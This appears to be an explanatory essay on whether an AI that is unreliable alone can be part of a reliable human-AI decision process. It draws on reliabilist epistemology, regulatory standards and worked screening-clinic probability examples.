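# Can an unreliable AI be part of a reliable human-AI process?

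## What counts as a reliable process built on an unreliable AI

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an AI system work on the same decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a family qualifies for a benefit. The AI usually supplies a prediction or recommendation, and a person usually makes the final decision. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that an AI that is unreliable on its own can still be part of a reliable process, provided the rules for using it limit its influence.

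An imaginary clinic screens 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Its AI examines each patient's scan and either raises an alarm or clears the patient. The AI's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, is 70%, so it detects 70 and misses 30. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 80%, so it clears 7,920 of the 9,900 healthy patients and raises false alarms about the other 1,980. Only 70 of the 2,050 alarms, or about 3%, are true.

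This AI is unreliable, but its output carries some information. Before anyone looks at a scan, a patient has a 1 in 100 chance of being ill. An alarm raises that to about 3.4 in 100, and an all-clear lowers it to about 0.4 in 100. An all-clear from this AI is still not enough to justify sending a patient home.

Component reliability is how often the AI is right when it decides alone on a given task. Here it is right about 7,990 of 10,000 patients, or just under 80%. That figure can be misleading, since someone who cleared every patient would be right 99% of the time but find no cases, so it helps to consider sensitivity and specificity separately. Process reliability is how often the final decision is right when people and the AI work together under fixed rules. These rules, called the interaction protocol, set who sees what, in which order, who decides, and what happens when human and AI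 disagree. The clinic could let the AI send out the letters, or have a doctor read every scan and treat the alarm as a second opinion. Process reliability would probably differ between these two arrangements, even though the AI's component reliability would be the same.

The link between the two is the AI's influence, meaning how often and in which direction its output changes the final decision. If the doctors ignore the AI, the process is as reliable as the doctors alone. If they copy it, the process has all 30 of its misses and all 1,980 of its false alarms. Direction matters because an output that only ever leads doctors to call more patients back takes time and causes worry, while one that leads them to send more patients home can result in a death.

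Even the order of consultation can change the AI's influence. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares two ways of combining an expert, an assistant and an AI by repeated averaging. Suppose the expert puts a patient's chance of illness at 10%, the assistant at 20% and the AI at 90%. If the two humans average their estimates first and then average the result with the AI's, the final estimate is 52.5%. If the assistant and the AI go first and the expert joins at the end, it is 32.5%. The three initial estimates are the same in both cases, but the AI's weight drops from a half to a quarter. A clinic that calls back every patient above 50% would call this one back only under the first protocol.

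### Three standards of success

"Reliable" needs a yardstick. The most lenient one in common use asks whether people do better with the AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that pools hundreds of experiments, call this augmentation. A stricter standard requires the human-AI team to make fewer errors than either the human alone or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call that synergy, but the more usual name is complementarity. In symbols:

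L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }

Here L is the loss, a score that adds up the errors each party makes on the same set of cases. The final standard is absolute. Someone decides in advance how many errors are tolerable, and the process is reliable if it stays under that number.

Any claim that a team "beats" its members depends on a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, because that judgement sets the weights in the loss. If the clinic counts every error equally, its AI has a loss of 2,010 and the rubber stamp that clears everybody has a loss of only 100. If a missed patient counts as much as 100 false alarms, the AI's loss is 4,980 and the rubber stamp's is 10,000. The AI has the lower loss once a miss counts for more than about 28 false alarms.

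The table shows four invented teams, each judged on 1,000 cases with all errors counted equally and an absolute limit of 50 errors.

| Team | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Better than the human? | Complementarity? | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 150 | yes | no | no |
| B | 400 | 450 | 350 | yes | yes | no |
| C | 60 | 20 | 40 | yes | no | yes |
| D | 30 | 300 | 35 | no | no | yes |

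Team B achieves complementarity but is still wrong more than a third of the time. Ferrario and colleagues warn that this can happen because complementarity is a relative measure, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing less badly together than either does alone. Team C stays within the limit, but the AI would have done better alone.

Team D is the awkward one. It has an unreliable AI and a dependable process, so in a sense it settles the matter: yes, the combination is possible. But the humans did all the work and the AI made them slightly worse. A more interesting claim needs the process to be good enough and also better than the people would have been without the AI, ideally with the same time and staff. (When the AI is worse than the human, complementarity and "better than the human" are the same test, because the human's loss is then the smaller of the two.)

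Real teams often resemble team A. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged the same chest X-rays or skin lesions with and without AI support. The data covered six settings and 8,723 readings, each of one case by one clinician. They scored every stated probability by its squared distance from the truth. Assisted clinicians did better than unaided ones in all six settings, though in two of them the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. They did worse than the AI alone in all six. A hospital that compared assisted clinicians only with unaided ones would have concluded that the team was the best option.

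Khosravi and Huo also cite a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, which looks more like Team B. The AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the humans alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a weak AI, since this one was nearly useless alone and the humans still did much better with it than without it. But even together they failed on more than two thirds of the tasks.

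Regulators use different standards for different products. For software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms and certain other scans, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order in the Federal Register (2020) requires evidence that the device improves the readers' performance. This writes the better-than-the-human standard into law. For triage software, which alerts specialists to urgent scans, the FDA's product description sets an absolute standard, an area under the curve (AUC) above 95%. The AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The clinic's AI would fall well short. This figure measures only the reliability of the software, so a hospital could meet it and still run a bad process.

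### What studies leave out

To tell which standard a team meets, readers need results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team, plus a description of the protocol. Published research often lacks some of these. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 1,955 measured effects from 451 experiments on people working with generative AI, but only 171 effects, from 54 experiments, came with a measurement of the AI alone. Complementarity is therefore unknown for most of the literature. Across the full set, teams beat unaided humans by about half a standard deviation. In the subset with AI-alone measurements, teams did worse than the better of the two members by about a third of a standard deviation. These averages cover different sets of experiments, and the subset may differ from the rest in other ways.

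The protocol is often missing too. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the full texts of 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 of the papers had looked like core evidence about people working with AI. After the full reading, 36 of the 74 dropped out of that group, some because they were background or theory and others because the text never made the arrangement clear. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Most of the others established that the AI was visible but not to whom, so readers can't tell whom it could have influenced.

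The word "team" does not do much to clarify the arrangement either. Shi and colleagues found 27 studies of one person with one AI, and 14 of those used terms such as teamwork or coordination for their outcomes. They compare a study of an endoscopist reviewing videos with AI support to one of a simulated intensive-care team of four working around an AI agent. Both studies are useful, but only the intensive-care one can provide evidence about how clinicians coordinate with each other. Shi and colleagues picked their papers to cover varied arrangements, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is across the field. Their audit also concerns unclear arrangements rather than missing baselines. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) also found, in a separate review, that many papers used "human-AI teaming" for any system that included both humans and AI, and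 gave no further information about the set-up.

### Ways to limit the AI's influence

The simplest limit is to let the AI flag scans but not clear them. In the clinic, an alarm might prompt a second look at a scan, while the AI's 7,950 all-clears would change nothing and a doctor would read those scans as usual. The doctor would still have the same chance of catching the illness in the 30 patients the AI missed. American triage software works this way under the FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020). According to the text on the legal site FindLaw, the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and standard care stays the default for every case. This limit saves doctors no reading, and the all-clears may still have some influence if doctors look less carefully when they see no alarm.

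Another option is for the human to judge first. The doctor records a verdict, sees the AI's output, and may then revise the verdict. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) calls this order "AI follows" and treats it as a separate category from "AI first". Because the first verdict is recorded, anyone can later compare it with the final one to measure the AI's influence, but recording it does not stop a doctor from abandoning a correct verdict.

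The AI can also defer, which means giving no answer on a case and leaving it to a person. It then has no influence on that case. On the other cases, it has as much influence as the protocol allows, which may be total. How well this arrangement works depends on how well the AI chooses which cases to defer.

Under a fourth kind of protocol, disagreements between the doctor and the AI are escalated to a third person, so neither can settle a disputed case alone. The EU's AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes picking out a face in a crowd. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, even if nobody disputes it. The article exempts police, migration, border and asylum uses where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The requirement begins to apply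 to such systems on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

Lastly, the protocol can require the AI to give a short list of answers instead of one. The AI might offer three possible diagnoses, and the doctor has to choose among them or look further. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) develops a version for repeated exchanges, in which users set rules for the collaboration and an algorithm enforces them by limiting the set of answers the AI may offer. A list influences the doctor less than a single diagnosis would, but if it omits the right diagnosis, it can steer the doctor away from one they would otherwise have considered.

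### What sets off closer checking

Most of these protocols treat some cases differently from others, so they need a way to sort them. A trigger is an event or a known fact that sends a case to closer checking. Five kinds of trigger are worth distinguishing.

Before the first patient arrives, the clinic knows from testing that its AI misses 30 of every 100 ill patients, so it can order extra readings. The triage rule in the Federal Register helps because it requires the label to describe situations in which the device may fail, such as poor image quality in certain groups of patients. But known low reliability only picks out whole classes of cases for extra readings, and a doctor cannot use it to tell which of today's all-clears is wrong.

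A process can use the AI's confidence to pick out individual patients for human review. The AI gives a probability with each answer, and a person handles any case where that probability falls in a doubtful middle range. This method misses the cases that the AI gets wrong with high confidence.

Using disagreement to find errors requires the human and the AI to judge each case separately, so it works best when the human judges first. How many errors it catches depends on error overlap, the extent to which the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases. When the doctors miss an ill patient, disagreement exposes the mistake unless that patient is also among the AI's 30 misses.

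Seeing errors can also make users check more, but the errors they see are rarely a fair sample. In the clinic, a follow-up test would reveal a false alarm fairly soon, whereas a patient the AI missed might return with symptoms a year later or go to another hospital. So doctors could easily come to distrust the alarms while continuing to trust the all-clears.

Staff can also monitor for decline by comparing the AI's outputs with later diagnoses, and step in if performance slips. This can be slow. If the clinic's AI fell from 70% to 60% sensitivity, it would miss 10 more patients per 10,000 screened, but chance alone typically changes the number of misses by four or five in either direction. The clinic might need several rounds of screening to be sure of the decline, and by then every patient in those rounds would already have had a decision.

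The phrase "low reliability triggers scrutiny" can describe quite different mechanisms. A clinic could have excellent monitoring and still have no way to spot the next missed patient.

All five triggers also depend on what people do once a case reaches them. People show automation bias when they accept a machine's wrong output that they would have rejected, or never reached, on their own. For example, a doctor who would have called a patient back might send the patient home because the AI gave an all-clear. The European Commission's text of Article 14 uses the term slightly more broadly, for a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people discount a machine's output because it comes from a machine, or because they have seen the machine err, even where following it would have led to a better decision. The clinic's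 AI raises about 28 false alarms for every true one. A doctor who has followed up many false alarms may begin to dismiss alarms unread, and would then miss the 70 true ones.

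## The philosophical case for judging the whole process

Suppose a patient of the imaginary clinic receives an all-clear letter. The patient has not seen the scan, does not know which AI the clinic uses, and could not judge the doctor's reading of the scan. Whether the patient has good grounds to believe the letter is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. Ferrario and colleagues base their answer on one of its theories.

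### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

The theory is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification. In Goldman's version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Beliefs based on eyesight, memory or sound reasoning therefore count as justified, but a guess does not, even if it is right. Goldman was vague about how reliable the process must be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold below 100% but presumably well above 50%.

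Goldman later illustrated the idea with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes another likely tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck. The clinic's letter could also be good by luck.

For beliefs that rest on other beliefs, Goldman added the condition that reasoning produces a justified conclusion only if the beliefs it starts from are justified too. A doctor who accepts "this patient is healthy" from an unreliable AI and reasons from there therefore ends up with an unjustified belief. But the doctor can instead start from "the AI raised an alarm", which is plainly true, and conclude only that the patient is somewhat more likely to be ill. An unreliable AI can thus contribute to a justified belief, as long as people treat its output as evidence with a known error rate.

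Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, and many philosophers find this hard to accept. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has perfect clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The theory implies that this belief is justified, which seemed wrong to BonJour. A patient who trusts a good clinic for no reason is in much the same position.

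Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Simulations involve too many steps for anyone to check, so researchers need other grounds for believing the results. On this theory, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that their ways of establishing reliability are themselves reliable. Evidence that a simulation is reliable can come from testing the program against its equations and against the world, from checking whether its results hold when the assumptions change, from the track record of similar methods, or from expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself.

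Every link in this chain of reasons has to hold. In one of Durán and Formanek's examples, a model of residential segregation starts from a random distribution of people, but the program that generates the random numbers is faulty. Researchers then cannot trust the results, however good the rest of the model is. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and requires more than a high score to justify believing a model's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level, so the network had apparently picked up a real pattern in the photos. Durán still thinks its output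 could not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network's design took no account of either.

A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had some success in the United States. But in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched local clinicians' best diagnoses.

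### From the AI to the interaction

Ferrario and colleagues keep this theory and change what it applies to. They give two definitions, which in plain words are:

- **For an AI alone:** a user may accept a computational process's output as adequate for a task if, and only if, the process is reliable for that task.
- **For a human-AI interaction:** a third party, such as a patient, student, manager or regulator, may believe the joint output adequate for a task if, and only if, a reliable interaction produced it.

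"Adequate" means good enough by the standards of the field. For predictions, those standards mainly concern accuracy, but high-stakes work also requires handling uncertainty carefully and using the tool only where it is meant to work.

In the AI-only definition, the doctor is the user who needs grounds for trusting a machine, whereas in the interaction definition the doctor is part of what the patient is trusting. The patient is also trusting the interaction protocol, since Ferrario and colleagues hold the task, the AI and the rules fixed while the cases, and possibly the qualified users, vary.

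Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, reach a similar position with a shorter argument. They argue that nobody forms a belief from a computer's output without interpreting it, so the interpretation is part of the process that produces the belief. They discuss a robot that helps police explore places such as suspected bomb laboratories. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take the door as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Both see the same output, but the more cautious person may be the only one forming beliefs reliably. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the process should have to be more reliable when the stakes are higher. A vague memory that the bank opens on Saturdays is good enough if a mistake would lead to a small fine, but not if it would be a disaster.

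Nobody can observe reliability directly, so Ferrario and colleagues rely on indicators, which they sort into three families:

- **Technical performance** covers how well the interaction works. The clinic's records might show that doctors usually overrule the AI when it is wrong.
- **Scientific fit** covers whether the process follows the standards of its field and aims at the right target. An AI trained to predict which patients earlier doctors sent for a biopsy would learn those doctors' habits along with the signs of illness.
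- **Institutional practice** covers training, monitoring and accountability. The clinic might repeat its tests whenever the vendor updates the software.

There is no formula for combining the indicators. Ferrario and colleagues say that each one's weight depends on the context, so two auditors could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the process is reliable.

Past complementarity is a central indicator of technical performance. If the team has repeatedly achieved it, then the doctor or the AI alone would have done worse. That is good evidence for the protocol, but a process can be reliable without complementarity. For instance, no team can outperform a perfect AI, but a doctor who always followed one would still be part of a reliable process.

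Complementarity does not guarantee reliability either, as team B showed. A team can also make fewer errors than the doctor overall but more for one group of patients. Suppose the team makes 40 fewer errors than the doctor alone among 900 light-skinned patients, and 10 more among 100 dark-skinned patients. That is 30 fewer errors overall, but the dark-skinned patients would have been better off with just the doctor. People can also calculate complementarity only once they know the right answers, so it cannot settle whether to trust the AI on today's scan.

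### The claim about unreliable AI

Ferrario and colleagues then argue that an interaction can be reliable even if its AI is not, as long as the protocol and the setting limit the AI's "influence on the final team output". They add that "low AI reliability can trigger scrutiny", which can lead to escalation and review, and eventually to complementarity.

They argue in a few sentences that this is possible, but do not test it with a model or data. The invented team D already showed that it is possible. Limiting the AI's influence keeps its errors away from the patient, but any improvement has to come from the scrutiny. In this account, people scrutinize because they know the AI is poor, so there is no scrutiny if nobody has noticed. If the clinic has noticed and responds by adding a second doctor, it could have done that without the AI.

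The paper's three examples help less than one might hope.

| Example | The AI alone | Complementarity | Institutional support | Overall process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist with an image classifier | well studied and documented | recorded and discussed | strong | highly reliable |
| Jack, a student with a chatbot | often wrong | stable pattern | weak | low reliability |
| Clarice, a forensic examiner with a voice-matching tool | highly reliable in validated conditions | often marginal | strong | can be highly reliable |

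Only Jack, a mathematics student, has an unreliable AI. He uses a free language model that makes plausible mistakes, skips assumptions and sometimes invents steps. Jack asks it for alternative calculations, tries edge cases, and compares its answers with his textbooks and lecture notes. He often catches its errors, and sometimes its solution leads him to correct his own. The third party is his classmate Lloyd, who has forgotten to do the homework. Ferrario and colleagues think Jack's record gives Lloyd some reason to accept the answers.

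They nevertheless rate the process's reliability as low, because nobody has properly validated the model for this kind of mathematics and no institution stands behind its use. So Jack's case illustrates that an unreliable AI can be useful, which is a weaker claim than that it can be part of a reliable process. The case also leaves open how Jack would have done if he had spent the same evening with only his textbooks.

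Clarice compares recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Her tool gives a likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, but only for recordings that meet validated conditions on length, language, disguise and similar factors. She and the tool usually agree, so working together adds little accuracy. The lab is dependable because of this restricted scope, along with peer review, proficiency tests and version control.

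Clarice's case may support the claim better than Jack's, although Ferrario and colleagues do not use it that way. Her tool would presumably do badly if the lab ran it on every recording, including very short or heavily disguised ones, but the protocol excludes those. An AI that is unreliable across the whole caseload can therefore be part of a reliable process, provided the lab knows beforehand which kinds of recording it handles badly.

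### The idle-component problem

If the protocol removes all of the AI's influence, the AI contributes nothing to the doctors' decisions, and it would be odd to credit it for how reliable those decisions are. This is awkward for Ferrario and colleagues because limiting influence is their main protection against a bad AI, and the more a clinic uses that protection, the less the AI contributes.

The best reply is that an AI can influence where people look without influencing what they conclude. Suppose the clinic's doctors read all 10,000 scans and miss 20 of the 100 ill patients, and the AI's misses are unrelated to theirs. The clinic has the capacity for 2,050 second readings. If it chooses those scans at random, they will include about 4 of the 20 missed patients. If it instead chooses the 2,050 scans on which the AI raised an alarm, they will include about 14. The AI has not cleared or diagnosed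 anyone, but the same number of second readings covers more than three times as many of the missed patients. The advantage shrinks if the doctors and the AI tend to miss the same people.

Complementarity alone would not prove that the AI contributed in this way. Doctors who know that their AI is poor might read every scan more carefully, and then the team would beat the unaided doctors even if the alarms were random. To test for this, the clinic would have to give some doctors the same extra time without the AI, or give them random alarms. The reporting checklist that Ferrario and colleagues propose includes the losses of the human, the AI and the team, but not a comparison of this kind.

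### Which process is it?

A clinic's record only helps a patient whose case is of the same kind as those in the record. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) argue that reliabilists have no principled way to decide which kind a case belongs to, and they call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". In their example, a woman looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree. Her method could be described as using her eyesight, which is fairly reliable. It could also be described as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, the window glass), which is usually unreliable. Whether her belief counts as justified depends on which description one chooses.

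The same problem comes up in clinics. If two doctors use the same AI under the same rules, and one is right 95% of the time and the other 75%, the process "a doctor at this clinic with this AI" is right 85% of the time, assuming equal caseloads. That figure would mislead the patients of either doctor. The problem is worse with chatbots, because every user words their prompts differently and an update can change the answers.

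A clinic has one advantage over someone glancing out of a window, because it can define the process before measuring it. If it specifies the software version, the training users need and the patients covered, nobody can pick a flattering description after seeing the results. The definition can also be fairly narrow. Schmidt and Blatt want separate assessments for different kinds of user, and *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) argues against counting every possible run of a process. But narrow definitions leave fewer past cases to measure. A patient might want to know how one particular doctor does with one version of the software, and the clinic might have only 30 such cases.

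This reply works less well for Jack. Only his own habits keep his protocol fixed, so his record gives Lloyd no reason to trust another student who uses the same chatbot.

### What outsiders can know

Even with a well-defined process, patients usually cannot check the AI's error rates, and often their doctors cannot either, so it is hard to see how anyone could know how much to limit the AI's influence.

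Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent bodies certify systems by testing them against recognised standards, so that patients can rely on their verdicts. Developers would have to tell the certifiers what the system's main parts are, which design choices were important, what problems they expect and what they have done about them. The certifiers would also have to look at how trained users work with the system, since testing the software alone would leave out the human part of the process. Computational reliabilism was attractive partly because it seemed to let people trust a system without looking inside it, but Schmidt and Blatt conclude that this is possible only to a limited extent.

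Some limits also work without anyone knowing the error rate. An AI that is allowed to flag scans but not to clear them cannot send an ill patient home, whether its sensitivity is 70% or 7%, as long as doctors still read the unflagged scans carefully. An unknown error rate could still increase the doctors' workload, because an AI that flagged every scan would double the reading.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024, a preprint of a chapter published in 2026) raises a more basic difficulty about how warrant, roughly the right to believe something, passes from the indicators to the result. It also raises the question of which properties earn a system credit for being reliable. A hospital may train its staff well and log every incident, but it is not obvious how that makes the all-clear in a particular letter more believable. If the hospital's decisions are good, it is also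 unclear whether the AI, the doctors or the rules deserve the credit. Durán chooses not to discuss what gives an indicator the power to confer reliability or how that power works.

Ferrario and colleagues reply that many indicators must support a claim of reliability, all open to challenge and reported in a checklist. A checklist makes the claim easier to dispute, but it does not explain how the warrant transfers.

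Measured error rates offer a better explanation. If the clinic audits a fair sample of its final decisions and finds that 2% are wrong, a patient can apply that figure to a letter from the same process. Good training and careful updates matter because they make it more likely that next year's letters will come from the same process. The patient doesn't need to know who earned the credit, but the hospital does if it has to decide whether to keep paying for the AI.

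Alvarado also argues that a system's internal features are essential to its reliability, and that errors create their own opacity problem. Ferrario and colleagues treat access to the internals as useful but often optional, and rely on monitoring and escalation to catch failures. That may well be enough to detect a failure, but finding its cause could still require examining the system's internals.

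### Whether the gain is worth the work

For a hospital with that kind of decision to make, Ferrario and colleagues propose a measure of net gain. They begin with the gross gain, the number of errors the team saves compared with its better member, and subtract the cost of working together:

gross gain = min{ L(human), L(AI) } − L(team)

net gain = gross gain − λ × c

Here c is the cost of the interaction, for example in staff hours, and λ is the exchange rate between costs and errors. If loss is measured in errors and cost in hours, λ is the number of errors an hour of work must prevent to be worthwhile. The measure applies only where the team has achieved complementarity, so the gross gain is always positive.

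Suppose that on 1,000 cases the doctors alone make 60 errors, the AI alone makes 200, and together they make 45. The gross gain is 15 errors. If working with the AI takes 30 extra hours and λ is 0.3, those hours count as 9 errors and the net gain is 6. If λ is 0.6, they count as 18 errors and the net gain is −3. The team still achieves complementarity, but the gain is no longer worth the extra time. Clarice's lab is in a similar position in many of its cases, where a small gain in accuracy could delay a hearing.

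Ferrario and colleagues leave the value of λ to each institution. The institution could base it on an existing policy, on thresholds that health economists already use, or on consultation with the people affected, and should publish its reasoning. A natural choice for a weak AI would be the number of errors that an extra hour of ordinary human work would prevent. If an hour of second readings without the AI prevents 0.6 errors, 30 hours would prevent 18, and the clinic would do better to spend its time on those readings.

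## Probability models of checks on a weak AI

Whether a clinic gains more from its AI than from extra human readings depends on how often the AI and the doctors are wrong, and on whether they are wrong about the same patients. The AI in the imaginary clinic still has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. Suppose the clinic's doctor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Reading alone, the doctor finds 80 of the 100 ill patients and raises false alarms about 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones.

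### The clinic's protocols compared

Assume for now that the doctor and the AI err independently. The AI is then equally likely to miss an ill patient whether or not the doctor did, and equally likely to raise a false alarm about a healthy patient whether or not the doctor did. Of the 20 ill patients the doctor misses, the AI finds 70%, or 14, and misses 6. Similar calculations give the rest of the table.

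| Doctor | AI | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | alarm | 56 | 99 |
| alarm | all-clear | 24 | 396 |
| all-clear | alarm | 14 | 1,881 |
| all-clear | all-clear | 6 | 7,524 |

If the clinic calls a patient back whenever either the doctor or the AI raises an alarm, it finds 56 + 24 + 14 = 94 ill patients, but it also calls back 99 + 396 + 1,881 = 2,376 healthy ones. This is 14 more ill patients than the doctor finds alone, with about 134 extra false alarms for each. If the clinic calls a patient back only when both raise an alarm, it has 99 false alarms but finds only 56 ill patients.

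Escalating every disagreement to a senior doctor works better. Suppose the senior doctor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and errs independently of the other two. The disagreements involve 38 ill patients and 2,277 healthy ones, so the senior doctor reads 2,315 scans, finds about 34 of the ill patients, and raises false alarms for 3% of the healthy ones, or about 68. Adding the cases where the first doctor and the AI both raised an alarm gives about 90 ill patients found and 167 false alarms. The clinic now finds more ill patients and raises fewer false alarms than the first doctor would alone, even though the AI is much worse than that doctor.

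But having a better doctor read 2,315 scans would help almost regardless of which scans they were. If the clinic chose them at random, they would include about 23 ill patients, and the senior doctor would find 21 of them. The ordinary doctor would find 61 of the other 77, for a total of 82. There would be 449 false alarms, 69 from the senior doctor and 380 from the ordinary one. Sending the senior doctor the disagreements instead takes the same amount of senior time but finds 8 more ill patients and avoids about 280 false alarms, so part of the benefit comes from the AI's routing.

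Some of that value does not depend on what the AI can detect in a scan. The table below adds three more ways to use the senior doctor, all with independent errors.

| Scans the senior doctor reads | Ill patients found | False alarms | Senior readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 495 | 0 |
| Disagreements between doctor and AI | 90 | 167 | 2,315 |
| Random scans | 82 | 449 | 2,315 |
| Disagreements between doctor and a device that flags every fifth scan at random | 77 | 167 | 2,345 |
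| All the doctor's alarms, plus random all-clears | 75 | 67 | 2,315 |
| Disagreements between two ordinary doctors | 93 | 53 | 973 |

The random device raises exactly as many false alarms as the AI. It raises no alarm on most scans, so most of the doctor's alarms become disagreements, which the senior doctor rechecks. That recheck removes the false alarms regardless of how well the device detects illness. The AI's ability to detect illness accounts for the difference between 77 and 90 ill patients found.

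A clinic with no AI could also have the senior doctor recheck all 575 of the doctor's alarms and use the other 1,740 readings to recheck randomly chosen all-clears. The AI protocol finds about 15 more ill patients than this alternative but raises 100 more false alarms, so it is better if missing an ill patient is worse than about seven false alarms. Most screening programmes would presumably accept that trade-off.

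The hardest alternative for the AI to match is a second ordinary doctor, shown in the last row. In this clinic, the second doctor would do somewhat better than the AI, finding more ill patients with fewer false alarms and less senior time, but would have to read all 10,000 scans.

### Errors on the same patients

Now suppose the AI still misses 30 ill patients, but the doctor also misses 16 of them instead of 6. The AI then catches only 4 of the doctor's 20 misses, and the doctor catches 14 of the AI's 30. Both catch 66. The senior doctor sees the 18 disputed ill patients and finds about 16, so the clinic finds 82 in all. The advantage over the doctor alone has shrunk from 10 ill patients to 2. The clinic could not predict this from a vendor's accuracy figures, because the AI's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

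*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that the errors of an AI in an advisory or audit role are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, so an imperfect AI still makes the system safer. This is plausible for lapses, since there is no reason to expect a tired doctor who skips part of a scan to skip the part that the AI misreads. It is less plausible for hard cases, where the image itself is ambiguous.

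Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the overlap between human and AI errors on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as whether a plan is unsafe or a model is lying. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of them and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%, or 1.7 times as many. In the imaginary clinic's bad scenario, that ratio is 2.7. The errors of two AI models were more correlated (0.60) than those of people and AI (0.41), so a person was a more independent check on these models than another model was.

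Developing systems separately does not guarantee that their errors are independent either. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson put 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, for both programs and doctors, and Amoei and colleagues cite evidence from mammography that lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

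Contact between the two parties can add to the overlap. Shi, Christ and colleagues found that unaided panels were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for panels that had seen its suggested answers. This comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The human can also influence the AI. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which the AI gave every one of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. Having the clinician judge first protects the clinician's independence, but the clinic must also hide the clinician's verdict from the AI to protect the AI's independence.

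The senior doctor can lose independence too. In the original clinic, the doctor and the AI err independently. If the senior doctor there adopts the AI's view in half the disagreements, perhaps because a careful reading takes effort and nobody checks, the clinic misses 12 of the 24 ill patients whom only the doctor had found and finds 7 of the 14 whom only the AI had found. In the other half, the senior doctor finds about 17 of the 19 ill patients. Including the 56 whom both the doctor and the AI found, the clinic finds about 80 ill patients in total.

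This process raises 1,074 false alarms, compared with 495 for the doctor alone. About 940 come from adopting the AI's view on half of its 1,881 disputed false alarms, 99 are undisputed, and about 34 come from the senior doctor's own readings. The doctor alone finds just as many ill patients and needs no senior readings, so the clinic would be better off without the AI.

### Letting the AI defer

Deferral avoids some of this by keeping the AI away from cases it handles badly. Consider a different task, where every error counts equally. An AI is right 70% of the time overall, but 98% of the time on the 40% of cases where it is confident. It decides those and leaves the rest to a person who is right 85% of the time. The process is right in

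0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.902

or about 90% of cases. On the cases it defers, this AI would have been right only about 51% of the time, so its confidence is doing nearly all the work. If its confidence carried no information, it would be right on 70% of the cases it kept, and the process would be right in 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 79% of cases. That is worse than the person's 85%.

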